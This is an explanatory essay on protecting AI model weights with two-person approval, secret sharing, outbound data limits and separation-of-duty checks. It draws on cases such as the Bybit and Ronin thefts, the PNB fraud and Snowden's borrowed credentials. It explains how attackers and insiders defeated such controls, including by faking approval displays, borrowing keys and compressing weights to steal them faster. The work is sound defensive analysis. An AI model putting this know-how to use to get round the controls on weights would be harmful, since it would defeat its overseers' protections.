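On 21 February 2025 Ben Zhou, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, logged on from home to approve what looked like a routine transfer between two Bybit accounts. Two other executives also had to sign, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. Half an hour later the chief financial officer phoned to say that all the ether, the currency in the account, was gone. The FBI blamed the North Korean government for the theft in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

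Bybit prepared its transfers with software from a supplier called Safe. After an investigation by outside experts, Bybit (2025) announced that the attackers had used a Safe developer's credentials to get into the supplier's systems. They altered the software so that the signers saw a legitimate transfer on their screens but approved a transaction that gave the attackers control of the account. The signers were real people using their own keys, but they all relied on a display from the same supplier, so one false display was enough to deceive them all.

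The signers could also have checked the transaction on the hardware device they used to sign it. In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published by Communications of the ACM, Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which helped investigate the theft, says they approved the transaction without verifying its full details there. Carelessness is only part of the explanation. According to *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026), a separate device often shows the details in a low-level format that is accurate but hard to interpret without technical expertise. An executive without that expertise can't tell from the code whether the transaction moves money or gives away the account.

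Bybit had made the supplier's display part of its approval process, so it had to trust the supplier's developers as much as its own signers. That holds even if Bybit is right to stress that the investigators found no compromise of its own infrastructure. A lab that buys its approval software has to trust its supplier in the same way.

The remedy is to show the approver what they are about to sign on a device separate from the software that prepared the request. The device should derive its description from the content to be signed, in words the approver understands. A group of wallet developers and security firms, with the Ethereum Foundation, launched a standard for such descriptions in May 2026. Because the descriptions accompany a transaction but are not part of it, Bruikman relies on independent reviewers to confirm that they are accurate. A lab's job is easier because it needs to describe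 only a few kinds of action on weights. In the engineer's case, the approver's device might show that the engineer will compare one model on two named clusters, that no files will leave, and that her access ends at two o'clock.

Google had designed something similar years before the theft. Everyone involved in an approval used the same type of centrally managed workstation, and Google's engineers worried that an attacker who took over one could probably take over others. Giving each person a second, more secure workstation proved expensive and hard to sustain. Google instead sends very risky requests to the user's phone, where it can impose stricter security. The phone displays the action, and a separate service signs a statement that the user saw and confirmed it. Barrett and colleagues call this three-factor authorisation.

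In their design, the phone belongs to the person who makes the request, and the second person approves on an ordinary web page. That works well against an outsider who controls the workstations, because an honest requester would notice an action she hadn't asked for. But a dishonest requester would confirm the action, and the approver would see only the web page. For model weights, the approver should have an independent display too.

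Bybit's loss also supports Google's advice about narrow actions. The same signatures that approved transfers could also hand over control of the account, so the attackers could disguise a handover as a transfer. An approval to read weights should never be able to change who controls them, whatever the approver's screen shows.

### How access ends and what remains in the log

The approver agrees at ten o'clock, and the engineer has until two. A short period leaves less time for someone to misuse her session, but if it's too short, she will keep asking for renewals and the approver may stop reading the requests. The period should be long enough for the task, with some margin. Four hours is reasonable for a comparison that takes two hours.

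Permission should expire automatically, because people forget to revoke it. The lab must also decide what happens to a program that is still running when the permission expires. Stopping it is safest but may waste hours of computation. Letting it finish helps honest engineers, but somebody could start a program designed never to finish. One solution is to let it run for a fixed extra period during which the engineer can't give it new instructions. Expiry also doesn't remove copies the engineer has already made, so the permission has to exclude copying from the start.

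Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that its time-limited permissions give its security staff less to monitor. If nobody has standing access, any use of the weights outside an approved period is suspicious in itself, so software can raise an alarm without assessing whether the behaviour looks unusual.

If a log entry records only that the engineer opened a session, an investigator can learn little from it about what she did. Barrett and colleagues therefore prefer to log small, specific actions, with a hash that identifies the exact file or command. The lab should also keep the reason she gave, any refusals, the text that the approver's device displayed, and his signature, so that an investigator can compare what the approver saw with what happened. The lab can also use the log to find access that engineers request every week and build a narrow tool for that task, which would remove the need for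 many of the requests.

### Splitting a key among several people

In the designs described so far, software enforces the approval rule, so an administrator who can change the software may be able to skip the approver. Thiergart and colleagues accept such software for their highest security level, but they also allow a cryptographic method called split knowledge. The lab encrypts the weights and divides the decryption key into shares, so nobody can decrypt the weights without enough shares, even if the approval software would allow it.

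The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way of splitting a secret among several holders in 1979. For a quorum of two, the lab chooses a straight line whose height at zero is the secret, and gives each holder a different point on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out the secret together. One holder alone can't, because lines through a single point can have any height at zero.

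Say the secret is 7 and the lab picks a random slope, which turns out to be 5. The arithmetic wraps around at 13, as a clock does at 12. The three holders receive these shares:

- Holder 1: 7 + 5 = 12
- Holder 2: 7 + 10 = 17, which wraps around to 4
- Holder 3: 7 + 15 = 22, which wraps around to 9

Holders 1 and 2 subtract 12 from 4 and get −8, which wraps around to 5, the slope. Then they subtract 5 from 12 and recover the secret, 7. Holder 1 alone knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 12. Every secret from 0 to 12 is possible with some slope, so she can't rule any of them out.

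For a quorum of *k*, the lab uses a curve with *k* − 1 random coefficients:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹

Here *s* is the secret, and holder *i* receives the share *f*(*i*). Any *k* shares determine the curve, while *k* − 1 shares leave every value of *s* equally possible. For a real encryption key, the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number with dozens of digits.

The method guarantees how many shares someone needs, but owners can lend their shares like any other credential, and fewer people can then meet the quorum. Share owners also can't tell from their shares what the others will do with the key.

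Once the holders combine their shares, the whole key exists on one machine, and whoever controls that machine can keep a copy and never need the others again. More advanced methods, known as threshold cryptography, avoid this by having each holder's device do part of the decryption with its own share, so no machine ever has the whole key. When a holder leaves the company, the lab has to issue new shares and make sure enough of the old ones are destroyed.

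Split keys are too cumbersome for the engineer's comparison, but they suit rare operations, such as opening a backup copy of the weights or replacing the approval system's master key. A quorum of three out of five would let the lab lose two shares and still recover the secret. For everyday requests, software is more practical because it can show a reason, limit the action and end the access on time.

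### Limits on outgoing data

Someone may still defeat the approval step by deceiving the approver, borrowing his key or recruiting him. A limit on how much data can leave the weights' environment helps in all three cases, because it applies regardless of who requested or approved the transfer. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) observes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used.

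The limit works because model weights are so large. At 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a two-terabyte model would take 200 days, even if the thief used the entire allowance. That gives the lab a chance to notice the traffic and block it. In May 2025 Anthropic described its limits as preliminary. It expects them to become low enough over time that stealing weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of its systems. Setting the limits had already helped the company by forcing it to learn how data flowed out of its systems.

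An administrator may be able to change software limits, just as they may be able to change approval software. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce the limit. They acknowledge that this approach depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to leave. A lab can help make this true by processing results inside the protected environment and sending out only summaries. It can also compress the model's text output, which generally shrinks more easily than weights do, and then set a lower limit without inconveniencing users.

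Thieves can compress a model before smuggling it out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this could cut the time needed from months to days, so a lab should set its limit with a wide margin rather than rely on the size of the stored file.

A network limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building, and it does little to protect small amounts of data. The 14,000 pages that Linwei Ding took from Google would probably fit within one day's allowance in the example above. The limit also doesn't stop someone from altering a model in place.

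Legitimate copies of the weights also have to get past the limit. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, any transfer too large for the limit travels on encrypted physical media, which the lab can count and guard. Other labs may prefer to raise the limit for a few hours. In either case, the people who authorize the exception should be different from those who approve access to the weights. Otherwise, two approvers who had been deceived or recruited could remove both protections.

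## Checking that the approvers are independent

A lab can build every part of the approval step correctly and still let one engineer complete it alone, if she knows a colleague's password or administers the server that manages his account. To find such gaps before somebody uses them, the lab needs an exact statement of what its rule should guarantee and a list of who can use each account in practice.

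### A test for separation of duties

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, give such a statement. Suppose a sensitive task needs *n* permissions, and the lab wants at least *k* people to have to cooperate on it. The policy holds if no group of fewer than *k* users has all *n* permissions between them. If *P*(*u*) stands for the permissions of user *u*, then for every group of *k* − 1 users:

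*P*(*u*₁) ∪ *P*(*u*₂) ∪ … ∪ *P*(*u*ₖ₋₁) ⊉ {*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ}

In one example, a company wants at least three people to take part in each purchase, which requires permission to place the order, record the invoice, confirm the delivery and authorise the payment. Alice works in both the warehouse and the finance department, so she can confirm deliveries and authorise payments. Bob works in accounting and quality control, so he can record invoices and place orders. The policy fails because the two of them can complete a purchase without a third person.

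In general this check is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Software can quickly confirm that a given group breaks the policy, but ruling out every such group may take a very long time. The difficulty comes mostly from *k*, the number of people required. Software can check a two-person rule by looking at each user in turn, but for a six-person rule among 100 users it has to rule out more than 75 million groups of five. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) proved a similar complexity result for a related check in a newer access-control model. Few labs will require more than three people for anything, so computing time shouldn't be their main worry.

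As a shortcut, many companies declare certain roles mutually exclusive, so nobody can be both a requester and an approver. Software can check this quickly for each user. But Li and colleagues show that deciding whether a set of such rules achieves the intended policy is again coNP-complete, and the answer can change whenever an administrator moves a permission from one role to another.

Two mistakes are easy to make, and either can let someone approve her own request. Some systems only stop a user from activating both roles in the same session, so she can file a request, log out, log back in as an approver and approve it. The other mistake is to check only that nobody holds both permissions at once. An engineer could then file a request on Monday, move to the approvers' group on Tuesday and approve it. The system should therefore check that the requester and approver named on each request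 are different people, as well as that nobody belongs to both groups.

### From users to people

Li and colleagues treat each user as a separate person and assume that holding one permission never gives someone another. Both assumptions fail in a lab where staff lend passwords and administrators can reset other people's keys. The test still works if the lab adds a relation, "can act as", between people and accounts. A person can act as an account if she can operate it by any means, whether through her own credential, a borrowed one, or the power to issue a new one. Her effective permissions are those of all the accounts she can act as, and the lab runs the test on people, using these effective permissions.

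Suppose copying weights out of the cluster takes a request, an approval and an export. Ana can make the request, and Ben can approve it. The export runs through a service account (an account used by software rather than by one named person), which Cleo operates.

| Who can act as what | Ana's effective permissions | Fewest people who can copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Each person uses only the account assigned to them | Request | Three |
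| Ana also knows Ben's password | Request, approve | Two: Ana and Cleo |
| Ana also runs the service account | Request, approve, export | One: Ana |

The official permission lists are identical in all three rows, so an auditor who read only those lists would approve the system each time.

The relation can also run through several accounts. If an administrator can reset Ben's key, and Ana can get into the administrator's account, then Ana can act as Ben. The lab can find many of these links in its own records, which show who can reset credentials, who administers each server and who holds the passwords to service accounts. Those records won't show private loans of credentials, but the lab can add one hypothetical loan at a time and run the test again. In the example, at least two people would still be needed after any single loan, whereas a plain two-person rule fails as soon as the requester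 can act as her approver.

### The Ronin bridge

A theft from the Ronin bridge shows that the official quorum can differ greatly from the real one. The bridge moved cryptocurrency in and out of the network behind the online game Axie Infinity. Each withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, computers that each held a signing key. In March 2022 an attacker forged two withdrawals worth about $622 million, according to Fortune (2022).

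Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators. A separate organisation, Axie DAO, ran another. In November 2021 Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on its behalf, to help with a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The attacker got into Sky Mavis's systems by deceiving one employee, and could then produce all five signatures.

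Withdrawals required five signatures, but Sky Mavis needed only one other party to reach five, and the leftover permission let it do without that party. Every signature was valid, so the bridge accepted the withdrawals. Ronin noticed the theft six days later, after a user complained that he could not withdraw his money. Ronin's *Back to Building* admits that the company had no proper system for tracking large outflows.

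Ronin raised the quorum from five to eight of nine validators and replaced the validators that Sky Mavis had run. It had originally chosen five because some validators failed to keep up with the network. A quorum of eight is vulnerable to the same problem, since two failed validators are enough to stop all withdrawals. Ronin also planned to expand to 21 validators within three months and eventually to more than 100, and to require human involvement in very large withdrawals.

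Ronin called the small number of validators the root cause. That explanation is only partly convincing, because adding validators would not have helped if Sky Mavis could still sign for most of them. A lab that splits a key among five executives should check whether one assistant keeps several of their devices, or whether one administrator can reset them all. It should also set an expiry date on any permission to sign for someone else.

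### What another approver adds

Even an approver whose credential nobody else can use may approve a bad request. A simple model shows how this combines with credential sharing. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let *s* be the chance that the requester can act as the approver, and *d* the chance that an attentive approver, if she can't, rejects a bad request. The request then passes with chance:

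*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)

With *s* at 10% and *d* at 60%, this is 10% + 90% × 40%, or 46%.

The lab might add a second approver who judges the request separately but whose credential has the same weakness, for example because both keep their keys in the same unlocked drawer. A requester who can act as one approver can then act as both. The chance that the request goes through falls to 10% + 90% × 40% × 40%, or 24.4%. Adding more approvers with the same weakness reduces only the second term, so the chance never falls below 10%.

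| Approvers required | All credentials share one weakness | Each credential has its own weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 21.2% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 10.9% | 2.1% |

The difference is small with two approvers but fivefold with five. A lab that wants very high security from a large quorum therefore has to separate the credentials first, for instance by storing the keys in different places and having different administrators issue them.

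A lab may do better with a check that doesn't depend on the approvers, such as software that compares each request's destination with a list of permitted clusters. If the software caught only half of all bad requests, regardless of who had approved them, one approver plus the software would let 23% through. That is slightly better than two approvers who share the same weakness, even though each of them catches 60%.

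### Can more approvers make things worse?

The model also assumes that approvers stay just as careful when there are more of them. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, questioned that kind of assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). American nuclear sites were rushing to add guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Sagan warned that adding more could make the sites less secure.

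Sagan gave three reasons. An added component can fail in a way that makes the others useless, as when a fire in one engine brings down a plane whose other engines still work. Similarly, an added guard may be working for the attackers. People may also try less hard because they expect a colleague to catch what they miss, which Sagan called social shirking. And an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks, which he called overcompensation.

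Adding approvers carries a risk, because any of them may be dishonest. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. For a lab, this is a stronger argument against a large pool of approvers than against a large quorum. If any one of 40 people can approve a request, an attacker has 40 people to recruit or steal credentials from. If a request needs three approvals instead of two, a dishonest third approver still can't get it through without the other two.

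Two approvers may each shirk if they assume that the other has read the request. In the model above, adding a second approver makes a bad request more likely to be approved if each approver's chance of rejecting it falls from 60% to less than about 37%. That would be a large drop, but it is conceivable.

Overcompensation is harder to put into numbers. A lab might raise its limit on outgoing data, say, because every transfer now has two signatures.

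Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that Sagan's effects exist but doubted their strength. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If an attack succeeds only when every guard fails, two guards together are 84% effective, and six are 0% effective. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added. The group's effectiveness then rises to about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it approaches 100%. He noted that no public data showed which curve was right.

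Bunn also wrote that more people can help, because a small group may not have enough people for a two-person rule on its critical tasks, and one traitor among 20 guards does less damage than one among five. But he warned that pressure to hire quickly can weaken background checks and training. A lab that doubles its list of approvers before a big release could have the same problem.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) puts Sagan's ideas into a computer simulation. Infiltrators among the guards made security fall as the force grew, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself but left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The simulation shows that the mechanisms can have these effects if they work as Sagan supposed. It contains no measurements of real guards, so it can't settle the disagreement with Bunn about how strong the mechanisms are.

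Two approvers can also give in to the same threat. Applegate (2014), in a presentation at Sandia National Laboratories, suggested that two-person control might protect better against insiders but worse against coercion. One of her cases was the Northern Bank robbery in Belfast in December 2004, where robbers coerced both keyholders by threatening their families. Both keyholders took part, so the robbery satisfied the two-person rule without anyone borrowing a credential.

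None of this justifies having only one approver. Even on Sagan's pessimistic figures, a second guard raises effectiveness from 75% to 84%. But a lab should not assume that a third or fourth approver would help.

### Two people who can each recognise a wrong act

The armed forces require more of a second person than a signature. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires each member of a two-person team to know the task's safety requirements and be able to spot a wrong act promptly. The NIST glossary defines two-person control in much the same way. Under the Air Force rules, both members must also have passed a reliability screening and completed the training. If one does something wrong, the other must step in immediately and report it. Staff must also report any time someone had the chance to tamper while alone, even if nothing happened.

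The instruction restricts who may work together. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and a guard who controls entry to a restricted area can't team up with somebody inside it. The instruction also excludes people with access to a category of secrets about how someone might set off a weapon without authorization.

A lab could copy most of these rules. It could refuse to pair two newly trained approvers and bar the engineers who maintain the approval software from approving requests, since they know best how to get around the software. The competence rule would be the hardest to follow. If an approver can't explain what the requested program does, the lab shouldn't count her approval.

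American missile crews have broken the rules together despite strict definitions. Two officers staff each underground launch centre on 24-hour shifts, and one may sleep while the other keeps watch, but only if the blast door is closed. CBS News' *4 Air Force officers punished for breaking nukes rules*, an Associated Press report from 2013, describes two cases that year in which a crew left the door open while one officer slept.

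At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, a maintenance worker walked in, saw the deputy commander asleep and reported it. She first denied it, then confessed and said that her crew commander had encouraged her to lie. At Minot in North Dakota, one of the officers admitted having done the same thing a few times before without being caught. The Air Force said that other safeguards had kept the missiles secure. *Citing 'rot' in ranks, Air Force sidelines 17 ICBM officers* (Burns, 2013) reports that 17 officers at Minot had lost their authority to control missiles after a poor inspection and other failings.

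In these cases both officers stood to gain from an easier shift, and neither reported the other. At Malmstrom, someone outside the crew reported them. A lab that always pairs the same two engineers for night work may have a similar problem, and an occasional unannounced visit or review by someone from another team would help.

A larger scandal followed at Malmstrom in 2014. Investigators looking into drug use found answers to monthly proficiency tests on officers' phones. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), the inquiry grew to cover 100 officers, and the allegations against nine of them proved unfounded. PBS reported that four officers, known as "librarians", were at the centre of the cheating. Others had known about it and kept quiet.

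The officers could have passed without the answers. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders treated anything below 100% as a failure and sometimes used the scores alone to decide promotions. The Air Force removed nine leaders at the base, and the wing's commander resigned. The Air Force also promised to put less weight on classroom scores and more on crews' performance in the field. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) reported that 16 officers had lost pay and received reprimands by early 2015.

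Dozens of carefully screened officers kept a secret from their commanders for up to two years, so a lab shouldn't assume that approvers will report a colleague who lends out a key. This doesn't show that the officers would have helped each other misuse a missile, since napping and cheating on a test are small temptations by comparison.

### Approving without reading

An approver who is honest, competent and free to refuse may still click "approve" out of habit. Public evidence about people who approve access to model weights is lacking, but Anthropic has published some about users of Claude Code, its programming assistant. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it *approval fatigue* when people see many such prompts and stop paying close attention.

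Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a better measure is how often people catch a dangerous one. In Anthropic's test, human reviewers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the software vendor Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands.

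If approvers of weight access were no better than this, a bad request in the model above would pass 88% of the time, up from 46%. They may well be better, because a programmer approving his own assistant's commands wants the work to continue and has no duty to anyone else, while an approver at a lab has been explicitly assigned that duty. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that people review poorly, because it was introducing the classifier to replace most of their approvals. Still, the drop within a session is a warning for any lab whose approvers handle dozens of requests a day.

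The most direct remedy is to send each approver fewer requests. Narrow tools and automatic checks can handle routine cases, and a daily cap can send any requests above it to a colleague before the approver's attention fades. Asking about larger decisions may also help. Hyrax reports that the same users rejected 39% of the plans the assistant proposed, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste, but even then the user had to look at the plan to reject it. An approver could likewise review an engineer's whole task once instead of ten separate commands. Rotating the duty, which NIST suggests as a safeguard against collusion, helps with fatigue only if it gives each approver time off from approving.

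A lab can measure how carefully approvers check requests by mixing in fake ones, each with a flaw that a careful approver should notice, such as the wrong destination. The system must block these requests even if somebody approves them. Bunn recommends that people independent of the guards design the exercises that test them, and people independent of the approvers should likewise design the fake requests. He also notes that guards always know when a mock attack is under way, but a lab need not tell approvers which requests are tests.

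Such tests give results slowly. If a team handles ten requests each working day and one in 50 is a test, it will get one test a week. After 20 weeks, a team that had rejected 12 of the 20 tests could have a true rejection rate between about 36% and 81%. The lab will get a usable figure sooner if it combines results from several teams or runs more tests.

If approvers' promotions depend on their test results, they have a reason to warn each other about the tests, much as the missile officers shared answers. The lab can avoid this by reporting results for whole teams and using missed tests to find out what was wrong with the request screen, the workload or the training.

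## Why staff lend credentials, and how to remove the reasons

Even an approver who reads every request carefully may lend her key to a colleague. Most of the public evidence on why people do this comes from hospitals, and it suggests that staff usually share credentials to get on with work that the access system is holding up. A lab that wants to reduce lending should therefore look for those obstacles first. But a dishonest colleague can exploit the same habit, as a case at the US National Security Agency (NSA) shows.

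### How common sharing is in hospitals

Hassidim, Korach and colleagues (2017), in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, surveyed Hebrew-speaking medical staff with a four-question anonymous online form. They sent it to people they worked with and posted it in Facebook groups between January 2014 and January 2015. They asked whether respondents had ever been given someone else's credentials, because asking directly about lending might have made people feel guilty and discouraged them from answering.

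Of 299 people who answered, 220 (73.6%) said yes. The 171 who gave a number had received 4.75 sets of credentials on average, and the highest answer was 25. All 45 residents (doctors in specialist training) had used someone else's credentials, compared with 38 of 66 nurses. The reasons also differed by profession:

| Group | "I had no account": group / everyone else | "My permissions were too narrow": group / everyone else |
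|---|---|---|
| Interns | 83% / 33% | 69% / 24% |
| Students | 77% / 28% | 56% / 25% |
| Nurses | 10% / 61% | 15% / 45% |

Hassidim and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each group works. Medical students may change departments every week, but registering for an account is slow, so they start work before they can log in. Interns on night duty take on tasks that their own permissions don't cover. Nurses' duties are more precisely defined, so it is easier to give them the right permissions, and they can pass any other tasks to a doctor.

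The headline figure is less reliable than it looks. About 2,500 people saw the invitation, but only 12% answered, and those may have been the people most interested in the subject. If none of the people who didn't answer had ever used a colleague's credentials, the true share would be about 9%. The survey also counted people who had borrowed credentials even once in their career, so a senior doctor may have been reporting something he did as a student. Nor can we tell from it how many people lend, because it measured only borrowing and one doctor can lend to a whole ward.

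Interviews probably underestimate how often staff share credentials. In a 2021 hospital study, *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most of the staff interviewed denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team said it happened. In a large 2024 survey, *Electronic prescription systems in Greece*, 80% of participants considered the national prescription system secure, but some of the others said employees inevitably know one another's passwords. A December 2025 review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, still lists shared logins among the ways staff avoid delays, but gives no figure for how many do so.

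### What the obstacles look like

For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, shadowed clinicians on their rounds and spoke to 19 security and computing specialists. They give examples rather than rates, and vivid examples are easier to remember than ordinary compliance. Still, they conclude that getting around security rules is normal in hospitals, and that colleagues often teach it as the correct way to work.

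Whole hospital units shared one password for a medical device and kept the password taped to it. One doctor's dictation system logged him out after five minutes and took a minute to log back in. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in. At another hospital, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard to stop the computers from locking. Some clinicians left their session open for the next person as a "professional courtesy", even during security training.

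Permissions also caused trouble, because residents change services every 30 days and somebody has to update their access each time. A resident may also need to advise on a former patient whose record she can no longer open. Stronger identification didn't always help. One large city hospital required a doctor's thumbprint on every death certificate, but the thumbprint reader could recognise only one doctor, so that doctor signed all the certificates.

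These people meant no harm, but sharing credentials helps people who intend it. Koppel and colleagues also mention a hospital technician who used a physician's PIN to create fake reports for patients.

Office workers behave similarly, even with no patients at risk. In 1999 Anne Adams and Angela Sasse argued in *Users Are Not the Enemy* that people break password rules largely because the rules make impossible or conflicting demands on them. They also found that many users knew little about real threats and made up their own picture of them. If anyone could walk into the building, these users saw little point in protecting a password. Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich (2001) summarise that work in *Transforming the “Weakest Link”* and add further studies, mostly at the telecoms company BT.

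At BT, employees had 16 passwords on average. Ordinary users accounted for 91.7% of password resets, although security staff blamed the rising number of forgotten passwords on a few careless people. Of the calls from supposed repeat offenders, 30% came from temporary staff, whose problems were largely administrative. A reset could take 15 minutes, and Sasse and colleagues point out that an employee whose customer wants a quote now can't wait that long. There was plenty of evidence that people borrowed a colleague's password instead.

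Interviews with 17 people, ten of them at BT, also revealed a social reason. Many users saw sharing a password as a sign of trust, so refusing to share implied distrust. Even locking the screen before stepping away could offend the person at the next desk. This matters for a two-person rule because the approver and the requester often know each other well. An approver who refuses to lend the requester her key may feel that she is accusing him of something.

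### Punjab National Bank

Banks use the SWIFT network to send one another payment instructions and guarantees. Different people normally enter, check and authorise each message, using their own passwords. A shared password reportedly undermined this separation of duties in India's largest bank fraud, which came to light at Punjab National Bank (PNB) in 2018.

Gokulnath Shetty was a deputy manager at a PNB branch in Mumbai. According to Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (2018), he told investigators after his arrest that he had obtained, without permission, a password for authorising the bank's guarantees, which are promises to pay. He reportedly also said he had shared it with employees and directors of companies owned by the jeweller Nirav Modi. If so, the bank's customers could authorise its guarantees themselves.

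Those promises were letters of undertaking, in which PNB guaranteed loans that other banks' overseas branches made to its customers. Taxscan reports that, according to India's Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), PNB officials issued many of these letters between 2011 and 2017 without an approved credit limit or a cash deposit. The officials also left them out of the core banking system, where the bank kept its accounts. The whole fraud allegedly also involved Modi's uncle Mehul Choksi, and the International Chamber of Commerce puts it at $2 billion.

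The missing entries mattered at least as much as the password. A clerk who compared each day's outgoing SWIFT messages with the core banking system would have found guarantees that didn't appear in the accounts, whoever had authorised them. A lab can similarly compare approved requests with the copies of weights that exist.

India's central bank had warned banks to safeguard their SWIFT operations. The CBI says that PNB officials ignored its circulars and misled it about what they had done. According to the court order in *K.V. Brahmaji Rao* (2025), the lawyer for one of the accused, a former executive director, argued that his client made policy for a bank with more than 7,000 branches, that Shetty was responsible for the SWIFT entries, and that negligence alone is not an offence. Whatever the court decides, a manager who receives a warning about credentials should have to confirm that every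 site has acted on it. In March 2018 the central bank banned banks from issuing letters of undertaking for imports.

The account of the password remains an allegation. Verdictum's *He Is Aged 65 And Incarcerated Almost For 6 Years Awaiting Trial* reports that the Bombay High Court granted Shetty bail. Modi has spent years fighting extradition from Britain. In March 2026 a British court refused to reopen his appeal, according to *Nirav Modi application to reopen extradition appeal refused* (2026) by 3 Raymond Buildings, the chambers of the barristers who represented India.

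### Snowden and the borrowed certificate

In June 2013 journalists began to publish secret documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor and system administrator, had taken from the NSA. *Congressional Notification* (Bauman, 2014), a memo to Congress from the NSA's legislative affairs office, reports that on 18 June a civilian employee of the agency told the FBI he had let Snowden use his digital certificate to gain access that he knew the agency had denied Snowden. The certificate is a kind of electronic identity card that the agency's network accepts together with a password. The employee also typed his password at Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, and Snowden captured it without his knowledge, which gave Snowden even wider access.

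Bauman says the employee didn't know Snowden planned to disclose anything. The NSA suspended the employee's access, revoked his clearance in November 2013 and proposed to dismiss him. He resigned in January 2014. The agency also barred a member of the armed forces and a contractor from its information and premises, but Bauman doesn't explain what they had done.

Reuters, citing an unidentified source, reported that Snowden might have persuaded 20 to 25 colleagues in Hawaii to give him their logins by saying he needed them for his work. In January 2014, before the NSA memo became public, Snowden denied taking colleagues' passwords and called the report "simply wrong" (ABC News, *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords*, 2014). Time's *NSA Memo Says Snowden Tricked Colleague to Get Password* took the memo as support for the claim that he had stolen a password.

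The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) concluded that Snowden had asked several colleagues for their credentials. The committee interviewed neither Snowden nor those colleagues, to avoid disturbing a possible trial, and relied on officials who had read reports of the colleagues' interviews. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden and other critics vehemently rejected the committee's conclusions.

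The evidence is strongest for a single loan, because the lender admitted it to the FBI and lost his career over it. The evidence for 20 or more loans is weak. The single loan explains only part of what Snowden took, since the committee found that he used his own administrator privileges to search colleagues' network drives.

The NSA case differs from most of the hospital loans. An intern without an account is waiting for access that everybody agrees she should have, whereas the NSA had already considered Snowden's access and refused it. His colleague overruled that decision alone, probably without seeing it that way.

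On the day of the employee's admission, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency was working on a two-person rule for system administrators. He estimated that it had about 1,000 administrators, mostly contractors, according to the House Intelligence Committee's transcript, *Disclosure of National Security Agency Surveillance Programs* (2013). In *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a later report that an administrator could now access or move key information only with another administrator present. The NSA had also locked its server rooms so that only a team of two could enter. The agency had some 15,000 sites to change, and an audit later found that it had not carried out its reforms effectively.

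A second administrator watching Snowden work might well have noticed what he was copying. But the colleague with the certificate was also a second person at Snowden's computer, and he helped. If an agency introduces a two-person rule without changing the favours colleagues will do for each other, the second person may help in the same way instead of checking the work.

### Finding out where people share

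Very little is publicly known about credential sharing inside AI labs. The intern's testimony in the Ding case concerns office attendance, not model weights. Hospital figures can't be applied to labs, which have fewer shared terminals and no medical emergencies to justify a shortcut. A lab therefore has to collect its own evidence, and it can use the hospital and BT studies to decide where to look.

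| Where sharing is likely | What to look for | What to offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent jobs at night | An approver's account in use while she is off duty | Approvers who are paid to be on call |
| Slow approvals | A request withdrawn after a long wait, followed by the same work under another account | Narrower requests and a target time |
| Pooled cluster accounts | One login active on several people's machines | Personal accounts with shared access to project files |
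| New starters | Weeks between someone's first day and first login | Access that works on the first day |

Records alone will miss many loans, so the lab should also ask staff. Hassidim and colleagues' question, "Has anyone ever given you theirs?", is a good start, with a time limit such as the past three months. The help desk is also worth asking, since support staff in the 2021 hospital study acknowledged credential sharing that most of their colleagues denied. Watching a few teams for a day, including one on a night shift, would show what the delays look like.

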